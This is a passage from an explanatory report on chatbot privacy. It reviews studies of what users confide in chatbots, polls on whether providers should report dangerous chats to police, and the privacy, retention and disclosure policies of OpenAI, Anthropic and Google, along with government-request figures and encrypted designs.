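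The lack of any detectable effect from the recipient or purpose is harder to interpret. Participants rated sharing chats with a government agency, an insurance company or a charitable foundation about the same as sharing them with a hospital. Giving "fighting terrorism" as the purpose did not detectably raise approval, and any increase within the margin of error would be less than one point. The researchers suggest that people may see any sharing of their chats as a problem, regardless of the recipient or purpose.

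Many participants may also have been skimming. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but dropped the rule for the main study because it made the survey noticeably longer and people liked it less. A five-second minimum would hardly slow down anyone reading a whole paragraph carefully. The details that had an effect also came in the last three sentences of every scenario, while the recipient, country and purpose all came in the first. That could be a coincidence, but skimming would produce the same pattern.

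People distinguish between purposes when researchers ask about them one at a time. Participants in the experiment also rated their willingness to let chatbots use their chat history, and the averages were 63 out of 100 for giving more personalised answers, 33 for moderating what they see on social media, and 27 for making their posts more popular. This is close to what contextual integrity would predict, since people object when the same information moves into a different setting.

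Malki and colleagues also found that concern varied with how chats were used. About 52% of their participants were quite or very concerned about a scenario in which advertisers bought insights from a user's chats about an illness, and 59% about one in which predictions from budgeting chats damaged someone's credit score. Fewer, 29%, were this concerned about chats being used as evidence in a criminal investigation, and a third weren't concerned at all. The wording may have contributed to the gap, because the commercial scenarios described a user whose chats were harmless, while participants could imagine a criminal in the police scenario. Still, the American experiment doesn't show that users don't care who gets their chats.

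The experiment provides even less evidence about emergencies, because none of its scenarios described a specific, imminent threat. "Fighting terrorism" was a general reason for sharing the participant's own conversations, which were presumably harmless. Someone can object to that sharing and still want the provider to call the police about a user who has named a victim and a date.

### Confiding in a chatbot that seems to understand

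A survey with fixed answers can't show much about why people confide in a system they doubt. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States between June and August 2025. They advertised the study as being about empathy and didn't mention privacy, to avoid attracting people already worried about it. All 21 participants had felt empathy from a chatbot at least once and had used one for therapy or companionship.

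Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classified 27% of US adults who use the internet as "companion users", meaning people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. The share was 66% among people who use a chatbot every day.

The interviewees described empathy as understanding another person, feeling what that person feels, caring about them, expressing support and giving practical help. Most thought a chatbot could not feel or care, and almost all called its empathy a programmed imitation. But almost all also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One interviewee, whose father had died in the past year, talked to a chatbot "a lot" about grieving, and valued that it remembered earlier conversations and told them their feelings made sense.

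Some people found it easier to confide in a chatbot because they knew it was software. One man said he could tell ChatGPT personal things without embarrassment because it is a computer program. But a woman who talked to chatbots about trauma said she would be less open if they seemed fake or robotic. Two interviewees felt manipulated when a chatbot offered sympathy after failing at a task, and one of them said this made her less open.

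These users knew they were typing to a machine, but the chatbot's manner still affected what they told it. Many had no clear idea where their words went, and about half wanted to know who could access their conversations. This is relevant to whether a friendly manner can create obligations for the provider, because one defence of providers is that users know they are typing to a machine.

A few interviewees (the paper's term for less than a quarter, so at most five people) went further and assumed that an empathetic chatbot would protect their information better. One of them compared ChatGPT with Flourish, a chatbot whose responses he had found empathetic. He said that if a company presented a chatbot as made for empathy, he would assume its creators gave security a high priority. With ChatGPT, he might assume that the company would train on his conversations and that someone might read them.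 His expectation came mainly from the product's stated purpose, and much less from its tone. If that is typical, a provider's advertising may shape expectations of confidentiality more than the chatbot's tone does.

Another interviewee compared chatbots with medical care before the researchers had asked about privacy. He said medical law requires healthcare professionals to keep information safe, whereas nobody knows who sees what goes into a prompt. He called privacy his biggest concern, but had still told ChatGPT about hard days at work and a difficult client.

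When the researchers asked what protections people wanted, one interviewee suggested locking certain conversations behind a password so that they would "stay private no matter what". Like the lock on a diary, a password would keep out a husband or flatmate who picks up the phone, but it wouldn't stop the provider from reading the log unless it also encrypted it. Others wanted the company to delete sensitive chats automatically after a few months or a year, or wanted an outside body to check that deleted chats had really gone. One man objected to how information was used within the chatbot. He had welcomed sympathy when he asked how to handle his father's death, but he didn't want it again when he later needed a quick answer about something else.

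These statements describe what people think should happen, and they are more specific than anything in the surveys. They come from 21 people whom the researchers selected for having felt empathy from a chatbot, so we can't tell from them how common such wishes are. The interviews also relied on people's own accounts of what made them open up, which may be wrong.

### Polls on reporting dangerous chats

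The clearest polling on whether companies should report users comes from Canada, where the question became urgent after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account seven months earlier but had not told the police. In March, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users in such situations (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Of these, 32% said yes, even if the activity was only "potentially" illegal, and another 45% said yes only if it was illegal.

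In total, 77% supported some kind of legal duty, though it is hard to say what the duty would cover. The question was about users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics", which covers both a planned shooting and a question about growing cannabis. Discussing an illegal topic is usually legal. The 45% may have meant that companies should report evidence of a crime, or conversations that are crimes in themselves, which are very different rules. The woman's sentence about her boss's car would be potentially illegal on a broad reading but would probably fall outside the narrower option.

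A second survey directly asked subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, whether chatbot companies should be required to report suspected imminent violence. Of those who responded, 77% said yes, 10% said no, and 13% were unsure (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*). Subscribers to a business site are not a representative sample of Canadians, so the match with the other 77% is probably a coincidence.

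Fewer than 1% of the same subscribers "greatly" trusted large technology and social media companies to safeguard their personal information. Canadians at large had similar worries before the shooting. In a nationally representative survey of 1,454 people in late 2025, 79% were concerned about chatbots violating privacy (*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, 2026).

A person can consistently want a company to keep chats away from advertisers and data thieves and to call the police when somebody seems about to kill. In contextual integrity terms, the two cases have different recipients and transmission principles. But there is some tension between distrusting a company and relying on it to decide which conversations the police should see. One subscriber was "uneasy" about letting companies define a suspected imminent threat, and another doubted that the government could handle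 the number of reports.

The Canadian polls and the American experiment also differed in whose conversations they covered. Tran and colleagues asked about "your" conversations, while the Canadian pollsters asked about a user, soon after a user had been in the news for a massacre. It is easier to favour reporting someone else. Neither Canadian question mentioned that a company usually has to scan everyone's chats to find the dangerous ones, or that some of the people it reports will have been joking. Respondents might have accepted both if told, as most people accept bag searches at airports.

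## What users do, from experiments and records of real chats

People can say in a survey that privacy matters without acting on it, so it helps to look at what they type. The oldest evidence is an anecdote about ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s. His secretary had watched him work on it and knew it was a machine. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote his 1967 account, in which she typed a few sentences, turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

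Weizenbaum's secretary was willing to tell ELIZA something that she didn't want him to see. In a later retelling by Richard Wallace, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that some other users refused to let him record their exchanges. These stories may have been embellished over time. Berry and Ciston discussed whether the secretary was a fiction or a composite, though by August 2024 they were fairly sure they knew her name. If Wallace's version is true, she was wrong about who could read her words, but still felt entitled to have them kept from Weizenbaum.

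### Who people think is listening

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, tested whether people are more guarded when they think someone is listening. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that a computer program controlled her, and others that a colleague in another room controlled her and could see and hear everything. They separately varied whether a program or a person actually controlled her, so a person was listening to some of the participants who thought they were talking only to a program.

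People who believed a program ran the interviewer reported less fear of being judged (an average questionnaire score of 16.5, against 18.6) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or a program actually ran it had no detectable effect on either score. One participant who knew about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

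The effect on fear was probably modest. The paper reports it as 0.75 standard deviations, but the test statistic implies about half that. The researchers also dropped more than a third of their recruits from the analysis, mostly for giving the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer. These scores measure how people felt, not how much they revealed. But according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, a journal article from the same team found that people who thought they were speaking only to a computer also disclosed more openly.

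Ho, Hancock and Miner found no such difference in 2018. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, their 98 participants chatted online about either their feelings or their plans for the day. Every partner was a person, but the researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot. One of the researchers reports in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that people who thought they were talking to a chatbot disclosed just as much as those who thought they were talking to a person, and felt the same benefits afterwards.

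Both results could be right. The human in the 2014 experiment was a hidden stranger controlling a character, while the human in the 2018 experiment openly took part in the conversation. People may object more to an unseen listener than to a human partner. If so, the 2014 experiment is the better guide to how users react to human review, since a provider's reviewer is also a stranger users never see.

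Newer experiments also disagree with each other. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had students in Germany exchange answers to personal questions with a partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, some written by people and some by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Among the 334 students in the relevant comparison, those who thought their partner was an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter. But they scored the same on a count of words about themselves, their emotions and other people, which is a crude measure because it can't distinguish a secret from small talk.

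Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found that people were less willing to confide in a chatbot than in a doctor in person. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that led up to the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor online and 3.85 for a chatbot. The difference between the online doctor and the chatbot was not statistically significant, and people who saw the online doctor's messages mostly agreed that they had been chatting with a machine, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Nobody actually disclosed anything, and people may be less frank with a real doctor than they imagine.

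What a chatbot tells users about its memory can also affect how comfortable they feel. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would remember nothing with one that promised to get to know the user. People felt more comfortable with the stranger when the first conversation was about loneliness, but not when it was about hobbies. The researchers logged both sets of conversations, though they didn't read them. Users could easily have mistaken the stranger's promise to forget for a promise that the researchers wouldn't store what they said.

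### What people do when a warning appears

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a replica of ChatGPT in two sessions, one to four days apart. The students summarised and classified texts, searched long contracts and drafted emails. The material was invented but contained names, addresses, Social Security numbers and similar details. The researchers didn't reveal that the study was about privacy.

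In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive material. One left out a few details but later stopped doing so, and the other hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the settings for opting out of training or turning off the chatbot's memory, although both were in the usual menu.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details, such as a phone number or date of birth. It listed the details and let the student remove each one, replace it with a fake or, for addresses and dates of birth, make it vaguer. The panel also had shortcuts to the two settings. One student again barely used the chatbot. Of the others, three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. Five students used at least one of the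 settings, and four began cutting out details by hand before pressing send.

The researchers designed the panel to miss some sensitive details, including financial ones. Only one student looked for the missed details. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were more, but did nothing about them.

Every student saw the panel second, after an hour's practice, and the details belonged to imaginary people. Ten students at one American university are also too few to show how common this behaviour is. Still, their concern for privacy is unlikely to have grown much within four days. The panel drew their attention to privacy and gave them an easy way to act on it. One student said he wouldn't normally anonymise anything, but that the panel made it simple.

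The experiment didn't involve confiding in a chatbot. A student can remove a Social Security number from a lease and still get a useful answer about it. The woman who is angry with her boss can leave out his name, but she can't get help with her thought of burning his car unless she mentions it.

In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI for job interviews, a sensitive subject because it can look like cheating. Some participants could edit their transcripts afterwards, and some of these also had software that marked identifying details and suggested replacements. The suggestions reduced identifying information, whereas people who edited without help sometimes added more. Yet all the groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how well people had protected themselves.

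### What collections of real chats contain

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of real conversations. Its data came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose creators offered free access to the models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to share their chats. Mireshghallah and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations, with no more than one from any internet address. They searched these with software that detects personal details and had GPT-4 label the sensitive topics.

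The software found personal information in more than 70% of the sample. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many conversations were requests for stories, whose characters have names too, so the figure doesn't show how many users were confiding in a chatbot. Sensitive topics that such software isn't built to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences, are better evidence of that, and they came up in almost 15% of the conversations. One user wrote about feeling lonely while their parents divorced.

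Much of the information was also about other people. One user pasted details for a student's recommendation letter, and another pasted a message about a business deal that named the other party. The software detected personal details in 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste whole documents without thinking about who appears in them.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) used a measure closer to what most people mean by confiding. The researchers used a model to sort messages from AI companion users into three groups: those with personal or emotionally vulnerable content, those that only mentioned the user, and those that did neither. The model agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. By this measure, a story full of invented names would normally not count as disclosure.

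The WildChat sample leaves out everyone who refused to share their chats, as well as conversations in other languages. It may also contain more secrets than usual, because the researchers suspect that some people used the service to hide from OpenAI, for instance when they wanted erotic stories or were trying to get round the model's rules. The researchers also looked at ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share, and found mostly explanations, factual questions and code. People presumably left out their most embarrassing chats. A typical user's log probably contains a larger share of secrets than ShareGPT and a smaller one than WildChat.

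WildChat's users agreed to let others see their words, but they didn't have to create an account, so they may still have objected strongly to having their names attached. Mireshghallah and colleagues leave open whether users were knowingly trading privacy for access.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude play 240 users with profiles from a US health survey, because collecting real chats would have created privacy risks. They instructed Claude to keep personal details private by default. A second model then tried to infer 21 facts about each user, such as age, occupation and history of counselling. It could recover 33–41% of a profile from one conversation, and its first guess was right about three-quarters of the time. The simulated conversations matched real counselling transcripts in how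 much they disclosed overall. They aren't evidence of what people type, but they show that a reader can infer things from a chat that the user never stated.

### Why worried people keep typing

Most users in the surveys called their chats sensitive, yet most of the students pasted in Social Security numbers without hesitating. Researchers call this kind of mismatch the privacy paradox. Some of it may come from comparing different people, since those who worry in surveys may be careful about what they type. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same 21 people about both their worries and their behavior. Many worried about where their messages went, but most did nothing to protect their privacy.

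There are at least five possible explanations, and each predicts that something different would change people's behaviour.

| Explanation | What should change behaviour if it is right |
|---|---|
| Indifference: users don't much care | Very little, even if protection is free and easy |
| Resignation: they care but think protection is useless | Protection that they believe works |
| Need: they want help badly enough to take the risk | Help from somewhere else |
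| Misunderstanding: they are wrong about what happens to a chat | Clear and correct information |
| No human judgment: they mind people reading, not software | News that a person may read the chat |

Some people are indifferent, like the one student of the ten who said of his own details, "I don't care". But most of the others protected at least some information once it took only a click, which suggests they did care. There is also some evidence of resignation, since another student doubted that opting out of training would keep her information from being used.

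The evidence for misunderstanding is mixed. Many people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) assumed that chatbot companies behaved ethically but were unsure whether anybody oversaw them. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders who used chatbots said little about privacy, and the researchers infer that many don't know their rights to medical confidentiality. This is weak evidence, because people may also say little about privacy if it doesn't trouble them or if they have given up on it.

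People often confide in chatbots both because they need support and because no human is judging them. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (2026), a study of adolescents, one participant talked to AI when they wanted company but felt they couldn't bother anyone. Another found it almost easier to open up "because you know it's not human". In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people who used a health program with a diary mode shared things they would normally keep private, including the death of a relative, mainly because the program didn't seem to judge them. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people's willingness to disclose health information was more strongly related to the benefits they saw in a chatbot (a coefficient of 0.38) than to the risks (0.15). This is consistent with people weighing the risk and deciding that the help is worth it.

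A better test would randomly assign users to see different true statements and measure what they type. One group could be told that staff may read the chat, another that the provider will delete it within a day, and a third nothing. If only the first group disclosed less, users would seem to confide mainly because no person is judging them. If all three groups typed the same things, researchers could offer some users a free session with a counsellor. People who confide out of need should then tell the chatbot less, while people who don't care about privacy would have no reason to change.

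### Whether disclosure gives up a claim to privacy

Few of the people in these studies both knew that staff might read their chats and had an equally good alternative. Their behavior therefore gives little support to the argument, which a provider might make, that conduct is better evidence than surveys and that people who really valued their privacy wouldn't type such things. The argument has some force for users who meet both conditions.

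Confiding in a chatbot can be a sign that someone cares who else knows. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure is not destigmatization* that people's willingness to tell an AI about mental illness doesn't show that the stigma has gone. Someone may tell a chatbot about hearing voices because she fears what her family would think, so it would be wrong to treat her disclosure as permission to tell others.

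How much people disclose also depends partly on the chatbot's design. In another of Kleinert and colleagues' comparisons, all the students thought they were talking to a person, but they revealed more when the replies came from the model. The model's replies also revealed more, and the researchers think the students were responding in kind. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes a similar pattern among users of the companion app Replika. A company that designs a chatbot to encourage people to disclose more has a weak case for treating their openness as a considered decision about privacy. The case is even weaker for facts that a model infers, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the user never chose to reveal them.

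### Whether users say less when they know about monitoring

Monitoring has a chilling effect if people hold back once they learn that a provider scans chats and may report them. The 2014 experiment is the closest test here, since people became more guarded when they believed a stranger was watching. But they believed the stranger was listening to every word as they spoke. A chatbot provider's warning would be vaguer, because software would scan the chat and a person might read it later, or never. People may ignore a small chance of a human reader, or they may worry more because they can't tell when someone has read the chat.

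Participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) said that a privacy panel had made them more cautious with chatbots. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". Privacy warnings are meant to have this effect, and users lose little if they only remove a phone number. Caution is more worrying when it leads people to leave out the thing they need help with. Some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed limited how they used chatbots to protect their privacy, and the researchers note that this often made the chatbots less useful to them.

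*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) covers women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health even though they worried about surveillance and prosecution. The women often thought chatbots were riskier than search engines or period-tracking apps, and they described how a chatbot's follow-up questions drew out more personal information. The study included only women who use chatbots, so it leaves out those who avoid them out of fear.

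A provider that searched its own logs for a chilling effect would have the same problem. It could compare how many conversations mentioned violence or self-harm before and after a news story about a report to the police. But if the number fell, users might have become more guarded, moved to another chatbot or gone back to a notebook, and the provider could not tell which from the logs.

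## What companies' policies let them read, keep and disclose

How careful chatbot users need to be depends partly on what the provider's terms let it do with their chats, and providers often revise those terms. The current consumer policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all date from September or October 2026. They cover only personal accounts, because businesses sign separate contracts.

### The rules for ordinary users

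The table draws on OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), Google's notice for Gemini and Anthropic's privacy policy. For Anthropic, it relies mainly on the policy text that took effect on 8 July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, and on the company's own summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The version in force since 10 September has the same test for disclosure in cases of serious harm, according to *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026).

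| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of policy | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the chat; five years for data the user lets it train on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deletion | Within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, security and legal duties | Within 30 days, with exceptions that include flagged chats | At any time, but chats that staff have reviewed stay for up to three years |
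| Temporary chats | Deleted within 30 days, with the same exceptions | "Incognito" chats, which stay out of the user's history | Kept with the account for 72 hours |
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out; flagged chats even then | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" |
| Advertising | Personalised ads on the Free and Go plans | None | Chats not used to choose ads |
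| Human review | Includes chats flagged for safety | Includes chats flagged for safety | Includes chats flagged for safety and a share of ordinary ones |
| Disclosure to the authorities | To protect the safety of users or the public, among other grounds | To prevent serious harm to people or property, among other grounds | Under Google's general privacy policy |

The settings in these apps mostly govern what a company does for its own benefit, and they give users less control over chats that raise safety concerns than over ordinary ones. A user can stop OpenAI from training on her chats but not from scanning them, because its policy provides for "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Google may have people read a chat for safety reasons even if the user has turned off "Keep activity" or opened a temporary chat. If Anthropic flags a chat for safety review, it will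 use the chat to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training.

Some of this is unavoidable, because dangerous users would switch off a safety check if they could. But that is a better reason for scanning chats than for training on them. Anthropic trains on flagged chats only to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance safety research. Still, if the company mistakenly flags a user's joke, she loses her opt-out.

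Google keeps temporary chats for three days, and OpenAI keeps them for up to a month. In the May 2026 version of its policy, OpenAI promised that it would not show temporary chats in the user's history or use them to improve its models. This helps a user hide chats from a husband who sometimes picks up her phone, but it does much less to keep them private from the provider.

If a user has allowed training, deleting a chat may not remove every copy, because OpenAI may already have made one without identifying details and separated it from her account. Wang and colleagues' experiment on inferring facts from chats suggests that an account of a humiliation at work can still point to one person after names are removed.

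In 2025, Anthropic moved closer to its rivals on training models with users' chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a new choice for users, who could "opt in". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is more accurate, because the policy lets Anthropic use the chats "unless you opt out".

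The companies differ most on advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI's April policy was the first to state that the company receives purchase data from advertisers. Under the current policy, OpenAI may use personal data, which includes prompts, to personalise ads for users of its Free and Go plans, depending on their settings. Meta goes further, having announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and ads in most countries, though it excluded topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting. Khan and Pozen's doubt about whether a company can be loyal to users while selling advertising now applies to some chatbots as well as to social media.

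### The tests for going to the authorities

Anthropic's policy lets it share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Before July 2026, the policy let Anthropic disclose data when it determined this was "necessary to protect the health and safety of you or any other person". The newer wording adds property and weakens "necessary" to "reasonably necessary", but it also requires the harm to be serious. Both versions allow Anthropic to disclose chats without a warrant.

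Anthropic's policy also covers serious harm to property, which on most readings includes burning a car. If the company believed the woman meant her sentence about the car, the policy would allow a report even if nobody was in danger and the harm was not imminent.

OpenAI's privacy policy is broader. It allows disclosure to protect the safety of users or the public, and also when OpenAI determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law. Read literally, this covers many harmless chats, but OpenAI has also described a much narrower practice. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*, OpenAI may contact the police if reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An idle threat to damage a parked car would probably not meet that standard.

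The narrower test is a better guide to what OpenAI will do, because it describes how the company says it decides. But the broader policy lets OpenAI change its practice without changing its terms. A user who relied on the narrower test and was then reported for something milder would have good reason to feel misled, even though the policy allowed the report.

Google's general privacy policy allows disclosures that the company believes in good faith are reasonably necessary, including to protect people's safety or property. Meta's covers sharing it believes is reasonably necessary to "protect ourselves, you, and others", as ConductAtlas quotes it, as well as to prevent death. All four companies decide for themselves whether a case meets the test, and no judge has to agree first. (A federal statute on stored communications may limit them further.)

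Police who ask for a chat face a stricter rule. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US police the content of a chat, except in an emergency. Anthropic requires valid legal process unless it believes that an emergency "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Anthropic should therefore refuse a detective who asks for the car conversation without legal process, although its privacy policy would let it send the detective that conversation without being asked.

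The difference exists because a detective without a warrant may be searching without specific grounds for suspicion, while a reviewer has already seen the words. But the result is the same for the woman. She may have heard that police need a warrant to read her chats, but that safeguard applies only when the police act first.

OpenAI's promises to notify users have a similar gap, because they don't cover reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. OpenAI promises to tell users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar promise about civil subpoenas, where the other side in a lawsuit wants the chats.

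### Self-harm

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI gave "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. The company was accepting something like the diary argument. It still scanned the conversations and directed people to crisis lines, but it treated a threat to oneself as more private than a threat to somebody else.

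OpenAI has since changed its approach for teenagers. In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Under the current privacy policy, parents and teenagers can link their accounts, and parents can then receive an alert if OpenAI detects "a serious safety concern". The links are voluntary and can end at any time, so the teenagers most afraid of their parents finding out may be the least likely to have a linked account.

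OpenAI's stated test for calling the police about an adult user still concerns harm to others. Its privacy policy is broader, listing the prevention of "harm to you or others" among the uses of personal data. An adult who tells ChatGPT about wanting to die can reasonably predict that OpenAI won't call the police, but no term rules it out.

The January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy both allow disclosure to protect the user as well as other people, and the July version adds the user's safety to the purposes for which Anthropic may use data. In practice, the company first offers help. In December 2025, it described a classifier that detects conversations on its app in which the user may be at risk and shows a banner with sources of human support.

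### How often data leaves the company

OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it gets from governments. In the table, "content" means things such as prompts and replies, and "other data" means account details and similar records. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the others come from its half-yearly reports.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for other data | Emergency requests |
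|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, almost five times the 17 it reported for the same months of 2024. Requests for content nearly doubled again over the next six months. Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. It also received 20 requests for other data and supplied it in seven cases.

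For a service as widely used as ChatGPT, 84 accounts is a tiny number, so a user who relies on "safety in numbers", as one participant in the British survey put it, can reasonably expect not to be affected by subpoenas and warrants. But the counts understate how often investigators read chats, because investigators can often find them on a suspect's phone without asking the provider.

These tables also leave out reports that companies make without being asked. OpenAI first gave a figure for these on 30 October 2026, when it said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline, so nobody can tell whether referrals are rising. The company plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027.

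Even without a baseline, the figure suggests that unprompted referrals now bring more chats to police attention than emergency requests do. In the whole second half of 2025, police made ten emergency requests to OpenAI and got data in response to one. The two counts cover different periods, and a referral may contain less than a full chat log. Still, someone worried about the police seeing a violent remark probably has more reason to worry about the provider's own reviewers reporting it than about police making an emergency request for it.

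OpenAI also gave no breakdown of the referrals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A more useful report would include how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those people reviewed, how many the company referred and how many referrals turned out to involve jokes, fiction or venting. Without the last number, readers can't tell how many of the 200 referrals may have averted attacks and how many led to frightening visits to people who posed no danger, though there were presumably some of each.

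Anthropic (2026) publishes no count of its reports about violence, but its transparency page lists the number of reports it makes of child sexual abuse material, which US companies must report when they find it. Anthropic made 15,079 of these reports in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI made 126,597. Most of Anthropic's came from matching uploaded files against known material, which requires far less interpretation than deciding whether a person means a threat.

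Anthropic's figures on banned accounts give a rough idea of how often its enforcement goes wrong. It banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed around 42,000 bans, roughly a tenth of those appealed. Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with violence, and people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate for police reports could be quite different. A banned user can also ask for the account back, whereas appealing to the provider can't retrieve a chat that has gone to the police.

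### How users found out what storage means

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google searches were turning up thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health and relationships. The users had clicked a share button, which created a web page that anyone with the link could open, and had ticked a box that let search engines find the page. OpenAI soon removed the option to make chats searchable and worked with search engines to take the results down.

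Many of these users probably wanted to send a link to one friend or keep it for themselves, although OpenAI could say they had consented because small text by the box mentioned web searches. In terms of contextual integrity, users who wanted this had agreed to one recipient, but their conversations became available to everyone. It is much harder to publish a notebook by accident.

The other event involved a change of owner. Character.AI, a companion service whose users hold long conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The next month, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that the attorneys general had objected to the sale. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion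 of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

A chatbot company provides the means of writing and also holds what its users write, which may be part of what makes the business worth buying. A bankrupt stationer's creditors can't sell its customers' diaries because the stationer doesn't own them. Character.AI's adult users chose to confide in one company, but another will have their conversations. They can delete their accounts if they hear about the sale in time, but they had no say in who the buyer was.

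The same could happen elsewhere. OpenAI's policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy "along with other assets", and Anthropic's has a similar clause. US bankruptcy law mainly restricts sales of personal data by companies whose privacy policies promised not to transfer it, so a provider that reserves the right to transfer chats has largely avoided that restriction. Neither company is bankrupt, and a buyer might keep every promise the seller made. But someone else may control a user's chats in ten years, so a provider's current reputation is limited assurance of how they will be handled.

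### Designs that keep the provider out

A provider can change its policy, but some technical designs prevent it from reading or keeping chats. These designs also limit what a safety classifier or a reviewer can do.

Running the model on the user's own machine protects privacy the most, but it leaves no provider to scan conversations for danger, so nobody will notice if someone repeatedly asks for help with an attack. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing.

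A cloud chatbot has to read the prompt to answer it, so end-to-end encryption can protect only the saved copy. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, saves chats with its chatbot Lumo only in encrypted form, which only the user's key can unlock. If a court ordered Proton to hand over old chats, the company would hand over text it can't read, and a buyer of the company would get the same.

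With this design, a provider can still scan each prompt as it arrives, but it keeps no record of earlier conversations. If a user makes a remark about arson, the provider can't check whether it is part of a pattern, so it may miss real threats or treat more harmless remarks as serious.

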